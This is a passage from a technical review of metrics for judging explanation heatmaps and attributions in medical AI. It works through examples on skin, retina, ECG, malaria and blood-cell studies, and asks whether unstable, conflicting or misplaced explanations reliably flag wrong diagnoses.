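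*MQG4AI* (Elia, Lopez and colleagues, 2025), a quality-management template for high-risk AI, describes a stability score for LIME and SHAP. The score compares explanations from models trained and tested on slightly different splits of the data, so it describes a model and an explanation method together and cannot single out a risky patient. It uses normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a measure from search-engine research that gives the most weight to the top of a ranking.

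In the simplest version, the program takes the variables in the order given by the new explanation, divides each one's original importance by $\log_2(\text{position}+1)$, and adds up the results. It then divides that total by the total for the original order. Suppose lactate has importance 3, blood pressure 2 and age 1. If the new explanation swaps lactate and blood pressure, the score is 4.39/4.76 = 0.92. If it swaps blood pressure and age, the score is 0.97, because that swap is lower in the ranking.

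Elia and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb that NDCG scores above 0.8 are good and scores above 0.9 are even better. But with these three variables, completely reversing the order still gives a score of 0.79, so a designer needs to know the score of the worst possible ranking to interpret a cut-off.

### Distance from the usual pattern

A program can also compare a patient's map with the average map for similar patients. In *Beyond Predictive Fairness*, Djoumessi and Berens (2026) developed a score based on this kind of comparison to test whether a model uses the same parts of the retina in different ethnic groups. The model detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes.

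They first divide each map by its total, so that its values add up to 1. They then average the maps within each group and compare the averages using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two maps $P$ and $Q$ with midpoint $M = (P+Q)/2$,

$$\text{JS}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}$$

With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0 for identical maps and 1 for maps with no cells in common. The consistency score is 1 minus the divergence. To use the score as a warning when the model diagnoses melanoma, a hospital could let $Q$ be the average map for correctly diagnosed melanomas and $P$ the map for the new patient. A low score would then mean that the new patient's map differed greatly from the average map for correct melanoma diagnoses.

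The scale is easy to misread. If map B were the average and map A the new patient's, the divergence would be only 0.07 and the consistency 0.93, even though one map peaks on the mole and the other on the skin. With one heatmap method, Djoumessi and Berens found average scores of 0.89 to 0.92 between ethnic groups, but scores of only 0.53 to 0.57 when they compared individual maps with the average for the patient's own group. A hospital that treated 0.9 as normal would therefore flag nearly every patient. To avoid this, it would have to base the cut-off on individual scores, perhaps by flagging the lowest 5%.

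An unusual map may simply come from an unusual patient, because lesions appear in different parts of the retina. The Jensen-Shannon divergence also does not measure how far attribution has moved, so a shift to the next cell counts the same as a shift across the image. Djoumessi and Berens mention the Wasserstein distance as an alternative, which does measure this.

### A second model that predicts errors

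Developers can train a second model to predict from several numbers whether the first model is wrong, instead of choosing one formula. Paxton, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025), in *Safer Skin Lesion Classification with Global Class Activation Probability Map Evaluation*, do this for photographs of skin. They compute a Grad-CAM map for every possible diagnosis and label each pixel with the diagnosis whose map is strongest there. From the result, they measure how much of the lesion and how much of the surrounding skin the model's attention covers. A small classifier receives these two measures and the probability of each diagnosis. If it predicts an error, the system withholds the diagnosis and refers the case to a person.

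Chapagai and colleagues used logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. Their inputs were the decision margin, the difference between the model's scores for an X-ray and for its mirror image, and the enrichment. A simplified version with invented weights might be

$$\text{log-odds of an error} = 0.2 - 0.8 \times \text{margin} - 1.0 \times (E - 1)$$

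For a diagnosis with a margin of 1, map A gives an error probability of 23% and map B gives 34%. The model was equally confident in both cases, so the whole difference comes from the explanation.

*Medical AI Encodes a "Feeling of Error"* (2026) trains a second model on inputs from inside a network that outlines cancers. The second model learns which internal concepts tend to accompany failures, and it also outputs how much each concept contributes to its predictions.

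A second model's output is easier to interpret than an entropy or a cosine because it estimates how likely the diagnosis is to be wrong. But developers need past cases with known errors to train the second model, and these are scarce if the first model is accurate. The second model's weights also depend on the hospital those cases came from. Chapagai and colleagues found that the right weight for enrichment changed sign between hospitals.

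### Choices that change the number

In *Architecture-aware Robustness Evaluation of Explainable Deep Learning for Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (2026), the IoU varied with the explanation method, from 0.035 with guided backpropagation, which traces the output back to individual pixels, to 0.226 with SHAP. Several less visible settings within a single method have effects of similar size.

**The threshold.** IoU requires a rule for selecting cells, and maps A and B show how much depends on it.

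| Minimum value, as a share of the map's highest | Cells selected in map A | Cells selected in map B | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 1, 2, 5 | 2, 5 | 0.67 |
| 65% | 1, 2 | 2, 5 | 0.33 |
| 80% | 1 | 2, 5 | 0 |

If agreement of 0.4 or less counts as low, the maps pass with the first two thresholds and raise an alarm with the last two. There is no standard threshold. Paxton and colleagues note that similar work on skin lesions typically uses 0.5, but doubt that this is appropriate. *Clinical Domain Knowledge-Derived Template Improves Post Hoc AI Explanations in Pneumothorax Classification* (2024), a study of collapsed lungs, uses 0.95. Chapagai and colleagues used Otsu's method, which sets each map's threshold at the value that best separates its high values from its low ones. For maps A and B, it selects the same cells as the 50% rule.

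**Normalisation.** Multiplying a whole map by a constant does not affect its enrichment, but how the program treats negative attributions does. Suppose a method gives +6 to the mole, +2 to one patch of skin and −4 to another. If the program drops negative values, as Chapagai and colleagues did, 75% of the attribution is on the mole and the enrichment is 1.88. If it counts the −4 as +4, the share is 50% and the enrichment is 1.25. Geiger and colleagues also cap each map at its 99.9th percentile, so that a few extreme pixels do not dominate. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) advises developers to report such processing for FullGrad, a heatmap method that is sensitive to it.

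Geiger and colleagues changed only the baseline image for integrated gradients and measured the share of attribution that fell outside the annotated disease on brain MRI scans. The share was 65% with a black image, 81% with a blurred copy of the scan, 82% with random noise and 84% with a white image. Switching from black to white therefore more than halved the share inside the disease, from 35% to 16%. Black was the best of these four baselines for brain scans, but the blurred copy was best for chest X-rays.

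Geiger and colleagues recommend a baseline that looks like a healthy version of the patient's scan. It should give the model almost no evidence of the disease, be a plausible medical image and stay close to the original. They generated such images with two kinds of AI model, and the share of attribution outside the diseased area on brain scans fell to about 0.60. They also prove that if the baseline differed from the scan only in the diseased pixels that caused the prediction, all the attribution would fall on those pixels.

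This has a drawback for safety warnings, because the map can leave out a shortcut and look cleaner as a result. If the generator removes the tumour but leaves a scanner mark in place, the mark is the same in both images and so gets no attribution, even if the model relies on it.

SHAP compares a patient with a sample of other patients, called the background sample. In a model that adds up weighted variables, a variable's SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the sample's average. Suppose each unit of lactate adds 10 percentage points to the predicted risk of sepsis and the patient has a lactate of 4. Lactate contributes +30 points if the sample is ward patients with an average of 1, and −10 points if it is intensive-care patients with an average of 5. Both values are correct, because each is relative to a different group. Chapagai and colleagues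 used 50 X-rays from the training hospital as the background sample, so their SHAP maps for patients elsewhere may partly reflect differences between hospitals.

Some versions of SHAP allow for related variables by estimating missing values from patients who resemble the current one. But they can then give credit to a variable that the model ignores. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) proves that this credit can be positive in one dataset and negative in another, even with the same classifier. The paper is about malicious software, but the proof also applies to a sepsis model that receives the patient's ward as an input and never uses it. The ward would appear to raise the risk in a hospital where that ward's patients have high lactate, and to lower the risk in a hospital where they have low lactate.

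Measures of location need an outline of the relevant region, called a mask, and another AI model often draws it. If the mask of the mole left out cell 1, the enrichment of map A would fall from 1.6 to 1.1 because of a mistake unrelated to the diagnosis. Paxton and colleagues had no masks for one of their two datasets, so they trained a separate network to produce them.

Chapagai and colleagues discarded masks from the training hospital with an estimated Dice score (twice the area two masks share, divided by the sum of their areas) below 0.7. For the other hospitals, they required both lungs and the heart to be present, the lungs to lie side by side, and the lung area to be between 10% and 70% of the image. They also extended the chest region into the lower corners of the lungs, where fluid collects. The resulting region contained, on average, at least 96% of each area that radiologists had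 marked as diseased.

### Checks before a signal goes into use

Randomising a network's weights, which hardly changed some heatmaps in the earlier experiment, has become a standard check. Chapagai and colleagues randomised the final layer of each of their two networks and compared the old and new Grad-CAM maps for 200 X-rays. The average rank correlation was 0.03 for the convolutional network and −0.13 for the vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches. Both networks' maps passed, since they clearly depended on what the networks had learned. Yet enrichment computed from these maps added almost nothing to error detection, so passing the test is only a minimum requirement.

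Elia and colleagues add a second test, which retrains the model on data with shuffled labels. An explanation that stays the same after this retraining cannot reflect a real relationship between the data and the disease. They score the two tests together as 0 or 1 and multiply the result by the stability score. Multiplying is sensible because a method that produced the same heatmap for every model would be perfectly stable but uninformative.

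Deletion tests check faithfulness more directly. The program removes pixels in order of their attribution and records how quickly the model's confidence falls. A fast fall should mean that the explanation highlighted the pixels that mattered. Geiger and colleagues tested this assumption by taking an ordinary map and setting everything outside the annotated disease to zero. If high scores depended on marking the disease, this map should have done well, but it did not on any of their three datasets. The model may have used information outside the annotated area, or removing pixels may have produced images so strange that confidence fell for that reason alone. The experiment could not distinguish between these possibilities, and Geiger and colleagues decided against using deletion tests to measure medical faithfulness.

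Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, propose that everyone who introduces such a measure should publish a short standard form, or card, with it. They reviewed eleven surveys and found that researchers often use one name for different measures, omit the conditions under which a measure is valid, and don't discuss conflicts between measures. The card has twelve fields in four parts: identity, scope, validation, and relationships to other measures. For the overlap score in the melanoma case, some of the fields might look like this.

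| Field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Target property | Agreement between two explanation methods |
| Grounding level | Functional: a computer calculates it without any human readers |
| Assumptions | The threshold is suitable for both maps |
| Gaming risk | A very low threshold selects nearly every cell in both maps and pushes the score towards 1 |
| Known failure cases | Both methods highlight the same scanner mark |
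| Handling of disagreement | What to do if the overlap is low but the cosine similarity is high |

The grounding level is especially useful here because it separates functional measures, which involve no human testing, from measures tested on human users and measures tested by experts in real use. A functional score doesn't show whether clinicians will understand an explanation or make better decisions with it.

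The card still leaves room for confusion because it has no field for a measure's range or for whether higher or lower values are better. The completed example, for the area under the deletion curve, treats a high score as good, but a better explanation gives a smaller area because the model's confidence falls sooner. A hospital that copied this mistake into an alarm would review the cases with the best explanations instead of those with the worst.

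## Do conflicting or unstable explanations mark unreliable diagnoses?

Two explanation methods may mark different parts of the same mole because the model had no clear basis for its diagnosis. Hagiwara and colleagues hypothesize that disagreement between independent methods reflects ambiguity in the model's reasoning, so it should identify the cases that are risky to rely on. Similarly, if a trivial change to an image moves the heatmap, the diagnosis may depend on something equally fragile.

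Conflicting explanations could plausibly mark an unreliable diagnosis. If a model has learned one strong sign of melanoma, then following the gradient, hiding parts of the image and averaging over the orders in which features are added should all highlight that sign. If the evidence is weak and scattered, the results depend more on each method's rules. But the methods define credit differently, so some disagreement is normal even for a sound diagnosis, and a warning has to detect the extra disagreement that comes with an unreliable one.

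*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) named this phenomenon and measured agreement in six ways, including whether two methods choose the same top five variables, rank them in the same order and give them the same sign. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, methods agreed more on which variables were in the top five than on their order. Disagreement for a neural network was similar to or stronger than that for logistic regression. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, cite that research as finding that 84% of practitioners had met conflicting explanations of the same prediction.

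*XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) also treats these conflicts as useful. Its software displays a random forest's rules beside the scores from three attribution methods, so that an expert can look for contradictions. The three specialists who tried it thought it could help people avoid trusting predictions too much. But users judge agreement by eye, and the examples come from credit and weather data. Neither paper tests whether predictions are wrong more often when explanations conflict.

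### The experiment with 40 skin images

Hagiwara and colleagues used AlexNet, an image network from 2012, to classify 40 test images from PH2, a public collection of magnified photographs of moles and melanomas. They compared two pairs of explanations for each image.

The score for the first pair was the overlap (IoU) between the Grad-CAM and integrated-gradients maps, after both were scaled to between 0 and 1 and a fixed threshold was applied. The second pair used concepts instead of pixels. Its score was the cosine similarity between two lists of how much each concept contributed to the output, one from concept activation vectors and the other from SHAP values.

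| Pair | Measure | Mean | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM and integrated gradients | IoU | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Concept vectors and SHAP | Cosine similarity | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.39 |

Alongside the 0.4 cut-off for low agreement, they counted a score of 0.5 or more as high. The published averages are enough to show that the lower cut-off does not work for the heatmaps. Cantelli's inequality limits how many values can lie far above an average, whatever the shape of the distribution. If the mean is $\mu$ and the variance is $\sigma^2$, then

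$$P(X \ge \mu + \lambda) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \lambda^2}$$

The cut-off of 0.4 is 0.27 above the mean, so at most 0.01/(0.01 + 0.0729), or 12%, of the images can reach it. At least 36 of the 40 therefore fall below it. The variance is rounded and could be as high as 0.015, but even then at most 18% of the images could reach the cut-off.

The misdiagnosed mole scored 0.363. If that score uses the same overlap measure, it is 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, and by the same inequality at most six of the 40 images can have scored that high. A rule that sends images back for review when agreement is low would then have to send back at least 34 lower-scoring images to catch this mole.

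The average overlap may be no better than chance. Two unrelated maps that each mark a share $q$ of the picture have an expected IoU of about $q/(2-q)$, which is 0.13 when $q$ is 23%. Hagiwara and colleagues do not report how much of the picture the real maps marked, which is needed to compare their overlap with chance.

The paper describes the concept explanations as more consistent than the heatmaps, but the heatmaps' IoU of 0.13 and the concept explanations' cosine similarity of 0.70 are on different scales. Two long lists of random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75 because all the numbers are positive. If the concept scores were also all positive, 0.70 would be unimpressive.

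The concept score does at least vary widely between images. Its mean was 0.70 and its variance was 0.15. With that mean, the variance could not have exceeded 0.09 if every image had scored between 0.4 and 1, so some images must have scored well below 0.4 while others scored close to 1. A score that varies this much could in principle distinguish safe cases from risky ones.

Hagiwara and colleagues did not test whether disagreement between explanations marks unreliable diagnoses, because they never compared diagnostic error rates for images with high and low agreement. They looked through the low-agreement images and found that many had ambiguous or complex patterns. But for the heatmaps, the low-agreement group was almost the whole test set, leaving at most four images for comparison. Their conclusion that disagreement is a meaningful indicator of risk, and not just an artefact of the methods,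 goes beyond this evidence.

They are more careful in their caveats, where they describe consistency as one signal to use alongside robustness tests, performance validation and human oversight. They worked with simulated scenarios in a single medical specialty, and they plan studies with clinicians. They also recognise that following their guideline G5, by displaying an agreement score beside a confidence score, could add to a clinician's mental load.

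### Why methods disagree about correct diagnoses

A difference in size between two marked regions can by itself produce a low overlap score. Suppose that Grad-CAM marks a region of 100 pixels and integrated gradients marks 10 pixels, all inside that region. The methods agree about the location, but the IoU (the shared area divided by the combined area) is 10/100 = 0.10, which counts as low agreement. This case is realistic because Grad-CAM's maps are much coarser than those of integrated gradients. Dividing the shared area by the area of the smaller region instead would give 10/10 = 1, but that measure would overstate agreement if one map covered most of the picture.

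In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of disagreement on a much larger scale. They trained networks to recognise nine findings on electrocardiograms (ECGs), such as atrial fibrillation, using 871,273 recordings from a hospital in Utrecht. For each finding they trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights, 90 in all. They then applied 12 attribution methods and produced more than 1.5 million maps.

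The methods fell into groups according to their mathematics. Integrated gradients and other methods that compare an ECG with a baseline had correlations of 0.34 to 0.96 with one another, while correlations between methods from different families were low throughout. The networks had an average AUROC above 0.95 for every finding, so low agreement was normal even in accurate networks. Agreement might have been lower still for wrong outputs, but Arends and colleagues did not compare them with correct ones.

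They tested which methods found the parts of the ECG that the networks relied on. They replaced the 1% of data points with the highest attributions, repeated this until they had altered 30% of the recording, and measured how far performance fell. With SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, the AUROC fell to about 0.50, no better than guessing. With most methods it fell to about 0.75. With Grad-CAM it was still 0.92, so the networks could largely do without the points that Grad-CAM had marked. When Grad-CAM conflicts with another method on one of these ECGs, Grad-CAM has most likely misidentified what the network used, so the conflict is poor evidence that the network's diagnosis is wrong.

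*From signal to bedside* (Bhardwaj, Vasudev and Jayaraman, 2026) points out that the ECGs came from one centre, all the networks had the same basic architecture, and nobody repeated the analysis on outside data. Grad-CAM may well do better on skin photographs, since it was designed for images.

The normal level of agreement also depends on the dataset. *Explainability in action* compared the rankings that LIME and SHAP gave for random forests on four health datasets. The average rank correlation was 0.66 on one dataset, 0.46 on another, 0.16 for breast cancer and 0.08 for diabetic retinopathy. A cut-off of 0.4 would therefore pass the typical patient in two datasets and flag the typical patient in the other two. Agreement also varied widely between patients, with a standard deviation of 0.49 for retinopathy. Some of that variation is probably noise, because the comparison used only the top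 two to five variables, and when only two variables are ranked, the correlation can only be 1 or −1.

### Agreement on the same mistake

High agreement can be misleading too. *AGRI-Fidelity* (2026), a paper about detecting poultry disease from sound, warns that a constant background artefact can produce high agreement among explanation methods and among models. In a medical example, if a model detects a collapsed lung from the chest drain, all faithful explanation methods should highlight the drain and therefore agree. They might even agree more than if the model had detected the collapse itself, since a drain is compact and has sharp edges while a small collapse can be hard to see.

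A hospital that reviewed only cases with low agreement would then miss the patients affected by the shortcut. Agreement still works as intended here, because it indicates that the explanation is probably faithful. But comparing two heatmaps cannot settle the clinical question of whether a drain is acceptable evidence.

### Direct tests against correct and incorrect outputs

Bitew, Almaw and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation*, come closer to testing such a warning. Their system finds parasites in photographs of blood smears, cuts out a small picture of each (a crop), and has six networks vote on the species. The species matters because *Plasmodium vivax* needs an extra drug to clear it from the liver. They explained each output with Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP and recorded how many of the three maps overlapped an annotator's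 box around the parasite with an IoU of at least 0.5.

| Maps that matched the annotator's box | Crops | Correct outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 251 | 73.8% |
| 1 | 612 | 81.0% |
| 2 | 1,272 | 84.4% |
| 3 | 712 | 89.5% |

Outputs with at least two matching maps were right 86.2% of the time, compared with 78.9% for the rest. More importantly, adding the count of matching maps to the model's confidence raised the failure-detection AUROC from 0.812 to 0.836. That gain of 0.024 is small, but it is more than twice the largest gain Chapagai and colleagues found on chest X-rays with their heatmap measure.

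However, this signal measures how well each map matches the annotator's box, not how well the maps agree with each other. Three maps that agreed perfectly on a staining artefact outside the box would score zero. Bitew and colleagues also measured agreement between the maps, which had an average IoU of 0.58, but did not report whether it was lower for wrong outputs. Their signal also needs an annotator's box for every parasite, which a clinic would not have for new patients. The clinic would have to use the detector's own boxes, which may be wrong in the same cases as the species call.

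As defined, the signal also depends partly on how large the parasite looks, because each map selects exactly 25% of the crop. Even a perfectly placed map cannot reach an IoU of 0.5 if the box covers less than 12.5% or more than 50% of the crop. The 412 crops that contain no parasite presumably have no parasite box to match.

The statistics are also a reason for caution. The accuracies in the table come from all 2,847 crops, including the 1,708 used to train the networks. Bitew and colleagues report the same 7.3-point gap on 683 crops from 60 images held back for testing, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 11.8. That interval looks too narrow for so few crops. If 70% of those crops had at least two matching maps, as in the full set, sampling error alone would give an interval of about 1 to 14 points. Allowing for the similarity between crops from the same image would widen it to roughly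 0 to 15. The result is encouraging, but a pilot this small could easily have overstated the effect.

*Enhancing Confidence and Interpretability of a CNN-Based Wafer Defect Classification Model* measured agreement between Grad-CAM and LIME maps on images of silicon wafers. Correct classifications with high consensus had an IoU of 0.528 and a correlation of 0.349, compared with 0.319 and 0.002 for wrong ones. These differences are large and in the predicted direction. But the correct group included only high-consensus cases, not every correct case, so it would have had higher agreement than the wrong group even if agreement were unrelated to accuracy.

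### Explanations that change when nothing else does

An explanation may be unstable only because the method uses random sampling. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran SHAP five times on the same model and case, each time drawing a different background sample of 100 records. In their opening example, two runs for the same confident loan refusal had no overlap in their three most important variables.

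On a diabetes dataset with 392 patients, a neural network's lists of the top three variables differed by more than a reference level in 30% of comparisons between runs. Hwang and colleagues set that level by simulating random variations on a shared ranking. The top variable was steadier, keeping first place in about 96% of runs. On a credit dataset with 45,000 records, even the top variable differed in 43% of comparisons.

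The result depended heavily on the choice of measure. When Hwang and colleagues used the ordinary distance between the two lists of scores, the share of comparisons above the reference level rounded to zero. Small changes in the scores were enough to reorder variables of nearly equal importance, so a designer could describe the same runs as stable or unstable depending on the measure.

Explanations generally varied more for predictions near 50%, but the ranking of variables also changed a lot for predictions above 90% or below 10%. On the credit data, some models' explanations varied more for confident predictions than for uncertain ones. One likely reason is that tiny fluctuations can change the order when every variable has a small attribution. An instability alarm could therefore go off for a patient whose diagnosis is not in doubt.

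A designer can make SHAP more stable by replacing the background sample with a few typical records found by clustering. On the credit data, this greatly reduced the variation between runs. But between 78% and 90% of the resulting top-three lists differed from those computed with the full background data by more than the reference level. These lists are not necessarily wrong, because the clustered background changes what SHAP compares each record against, but their stability is not evidence that they match the original explanation.

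It is sensible to measure how consistent each method is across repeated runs before comparing it with another. If two runs of LIME on the same patient have an agreement score of only 0.6, a score of 0.5 between LIME and SHAP is weak evidence about the model. Bitew and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their malaria study, where LIME used 100 altered copies per crop instead of the more usual 1,000.

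Running an explanation method repeatedly takes time. One run of SHAP on 9,000 credit records took Hwang and colleagues about 24 hours on a single graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per record. Five runs took five times as long, or nearly a minute per record. Chapagai and colleagues limited LIME and SHAP to at most 500 X-rays per hospital because the methods required so much computation. A minute's delay might be acceptable for a biopsy but would be awkward in an emergency department.

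### Explanations that change when the model is retrained

Retraining a network can also change its explanations. In the ECG study, maps for the same recording from networks with different starting weights had an average correlation of only 0.29 with Guided Grad-CAM, but 0.82 with SmoothGrad. Arends and colleagues also found that SmoothGrad's maps kept some of their original pattern after they randomised every layer of the network. Part of SmoothGrad's consistency may therefore come from the shape of the ECG, which is the same whatever the network has learned.

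Models can give nearly identical diagnoses for what appear to be different reasons. *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons* (2026) compared three lung cancer models and found agreement above 0.99 between their probabilities but below 0.26 between their LIME explanations. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found a similar pattern in 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets. Linear models and models built from decision trees gave different attributions even when their predictions were identical. A hospital that used disagreement between models' explanations as an alarm could therefore flag patients whom every model had diagnosed correctly.

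Elangovan and Ting show this on chest X-rays. They trained three networks to distinguish normal lungs from four conditions and saved each network at an early and a late stage of training. They kept only the 2,430 images that all three networks had classified correctly at both stages and measured how much the early and late heatmaps overlapped.

| Network | Overlap with LayerCAM | Overlap with Grad-CAM++ |
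|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

The maps changed considerably even though every diagnosis stayed correct. InceptionV3 was the most stable network with LayerCAM, while DenseNet201 was the most stable with Grad-CAM++. For InceptionV3 on COVID-19 images, the overlap was 0.720 with one method and 0.404 with the other. Elangovan and Ting conclude that stability depends on both the model and the method, so a manufacturer that reports it should name the method. Because they excluded all incorrect diagnoses, their results cannot show whether maps change even more when a diagnosis is wrong.

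A result from genetics is more hopeful. Zuo, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *A systematic evaluation of explainable AI methods*, trained models to predict cancer survival from gene activity in 6,248 samples covering 15 cancers. They tested whether each of six explanation methods picked the same 100 genes when they retrained the model on different parts of the data. The steadier methods tended to select genes with better biological support, and the researchers call stability a robust proxy for biological validity. This is a reason to prefer the steadier methods, but it does not follow that an unstable explanation for one patient means that patient's prediction is wrong.

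Retraining can also change the prediction itself, which is a more serious problem. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, trained each model 100 times. On simulated data with 5,000 training cases, logistic regression and neural networks all averaged 74.0% to 74.1% accuracy. Yet the neural networks gave the same person noticeably different risks from one run to the next. Changing only the random seed caused about as much variation as drawing a new set of training data. They found the same pattern in records of deaths within 30 days of a heart attack.

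They measure the effect on decisions with a flip rate, the share of pairs of trained models that make opposite decisions about a patient. If 10 of 100 models recommend treatment and 90 do not, 900 of the 4,950 pairs disagree, so the flip rate is about 18%. A high flip rate means that the patient's recommendation is somewhat arbitrary, which a clinician might reasonably want to know. But the flip rate is calculated from predictions alone, so to add anything, an explanation signal would have to detect something that comparing the predictions of several models does not.

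### Is a stable prediction more likely to be right?

In *Decision-Calibrated Explainable AI for Reliability-Aware Clinical Predictions*, Adejumobi and Adeniya (2026) compared stability with accuracy in three kinds of model that predicted deaths in hospital from MIMIC-IV, a database of critical-care patients. They assessed overall performance on 13,074 test patients and stability on 1,000 of them. To measure stability, they made small random changes to each patient's data and recorded how much the prediction and the attributions changed. Their system, DC-XAI, combines the two measures to label each prediction "accept", "accept with caution" or "defer".

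The results depended on the model. With logistic regression, accuracy rose steadily with explanation stability, as it must if instability is to serve as a warning. XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, often gave stable predictions that were wrong. With the neural network, accuracy rose and fell as stability increased, and unstable attributions did not reliably accompany errors. Adejumobi and Adeniya conclude that explanation stability is not enough to serve as a universal sign of trustworthiness.

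The mathematics of the models suggests why they differed. In logistic regression, the same random noise changes the log-odds by the same typical amount, $s$, for every patient. If the noise is normally distributed and $|m|$ is the size of the decision margin, the chance that it reverses the decision is

$$P(\text{reversal}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{|m|}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $s = 1$, that is 31% for a margin of 0.5 and 0.1% for a margin of 3. The ranking of patients by this probability is exactly their ranking by margin, so the stability of the prediction would have the same failure-detection AUROC as the margin and add nothing to it. The best result for stability may therefore have come from the model in which it was least needed.

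A decision tree gives the same output until a variable crosses one of its thresholds. If a tree splits patients at a lactate of 2 and a patient has a lactate of 3, changing the lactate by 0.1 has no effect. The prediction and its attributions would be stable even if the tree was wrong about this patient.

Evidence from medical images is similar. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* tested whether a prediction that survives small changes to the image is more likely to be right. In every family of models, consistency was on average worse than the model's own confidence at finding errors on unaltered images. On a retinal imaging task, many wrong predictions were stable. Consistency did add information in two settings, one of which was images deliberately altered to fool the model.

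*Uncovering Overconfident Failures in CXR Models via Augmentation-Sensitivity Risk Scoring* (2025) reports a more encouraging finding. Diagnoses were less reliable for chest X-rays whose results were highly sensitive to small alterations of the image, even when the model appeared confident. Like the consistency study, it measured changes in the model's response to an image and did not use explanations.

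The two findings may be compatible, because a signal can have a poor average score and still catch some of the few high-confidence errors. A hospital could check this by grouping past cases with similar margins and, within each group, comparing the error rates of cases with stable and unstable explanations. The same check would work for agreement between explanations, if the hospital had enough high-confidence errors to count.

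## Does the location of a heatmap reveal a wrong diagnosis?

A single heatmap might serve as a warning, without a second map for comparison, if wrong diagnoses tended to come with attribution in the wrong place or spread thinly over the whole image. Two studies from 2026 report this pattern.

### Blood cells and brain tumours

In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, Mehmood, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) trained three small image networks to sort white blood cells into nine types and averaged their outputs. They tested the system on 3,205 pictures of single cells from 16 patients who had supplied no training pictures. For each picture, they averaged the three networks' Grad-CAM maps and computed the normalised entropy, which is 0 for a map concentrated on one point and 1 for an even one. The average entropy was 0.44 when the system named the right cell type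 and 0.79 when it named the wrong one. It was higher for wrong answers in all nine types.

The paper reports spreads of ±0.08 and ±0.07 around those averages. If these are spreads across individual pictures, the two groups barely overlap and entropy would detect failures with an AUROC above 0.99. But the averages for the nine cell types have similar spreads, about 0.09 and 0.08, so the published figures may be spreads across cell types. In that case, the overlap between right and wrong outputs is unknown.

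Entropy also correlated at −0.91 with the system's confidence, so the diffuse maps mostly belonged to outputs that already had low confidence. Mehmood and colleagues did not test whether entropy caught errors that confidence missed. They ran the classifier on 2,000 pictures from another collection, where its accuracy was 94%, but they show only example heatmaps for those pictures and do not compare the entropy of right and wrong outputs. They call the original difference descriptive because the pictures came from only 16 patients, and pictures from the same patient resemble each other.

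The same paper sorts the test pictures by whether the heatmap was in the right place.

| Heatmap | Right cell type | Wrong cell type |
|---|---|---|
| In the right place | 96.2% | 1.8% |
| In the wrong place | 0.9% | 0.6% |

A misplaced heatmap would be a fairly good warning of a wrong diagnosis, since 40% of the outputs with one were wrong, compared with about 2% of the others. But it would miss three quarters of the errors, because their heatmaps were in the right place. The percentages don't fit the rest of the paper very well. They imply about 48 misplaced heatmaps, while Mehmood and colleagues count 110 elsewhere, and an error rate of 2.4%, while the system's reported accuracy is about 99%.

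Three blood pathologists also judged 150 of the heatmaps by eye, including 15 from wrong outputs. In nine of those 15 cases, the pathologist reported trusting the output less because of the heatmap, and in the other six, trust stayed the same or rose. But the pathologists answered after learning the true cell type, so the nine cases do not show that the heatmap exposed the error. The paper also reports that trust fell in only 1.3% of the 150 cases, which would be two cases, fewer than the nine above.

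The evidence from brain tumours is weaker. Sharma (2026), in *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction*, trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer to sort MRI images into three kinds of tumour and no tumour. On 1,112 test images, their average accuracies were 96.4% and 96.2%. Sharma observed that when a network was wrong, its attribution tended to scatter across the image or fall outside the tumour. However, Sharma judged this by eye and did not count how often it happened, and all eight published examples are correct classifications. The images came from one public collection that does not record which hospitals made the scans.

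Sharma notes that the scattered maps belonged to cases the networks were uncertain about. To measure uncertainty, the software ran each image through the network 20 times with random parts of the network switched off, averaged the probabilities of the four diagnoses and computed the entropy of that average, which is different from the entropy of the heatmap. Withholding the most uncertain 5% of images raised accuracy on the rest to 98.0%. For the transformer, this means the 56 withheld images included about half of its 43 errors. Scattered heatmaps would be useful if they exposed some of the other half, but Sharma did not test whether they do. The collection lacks patient identifiers, so scans of one patient may appear in both the training and the test images. Sharma warns that this could make the uncertainty measure look more reliable than it would be for new patients.

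### Good heatmaps on wrong diagnoses

If a network misclassifies one type of lung abnormality as another, its heatmap will probably still cover the abnormality. A radiologist who checks only the location would then not notice the error.

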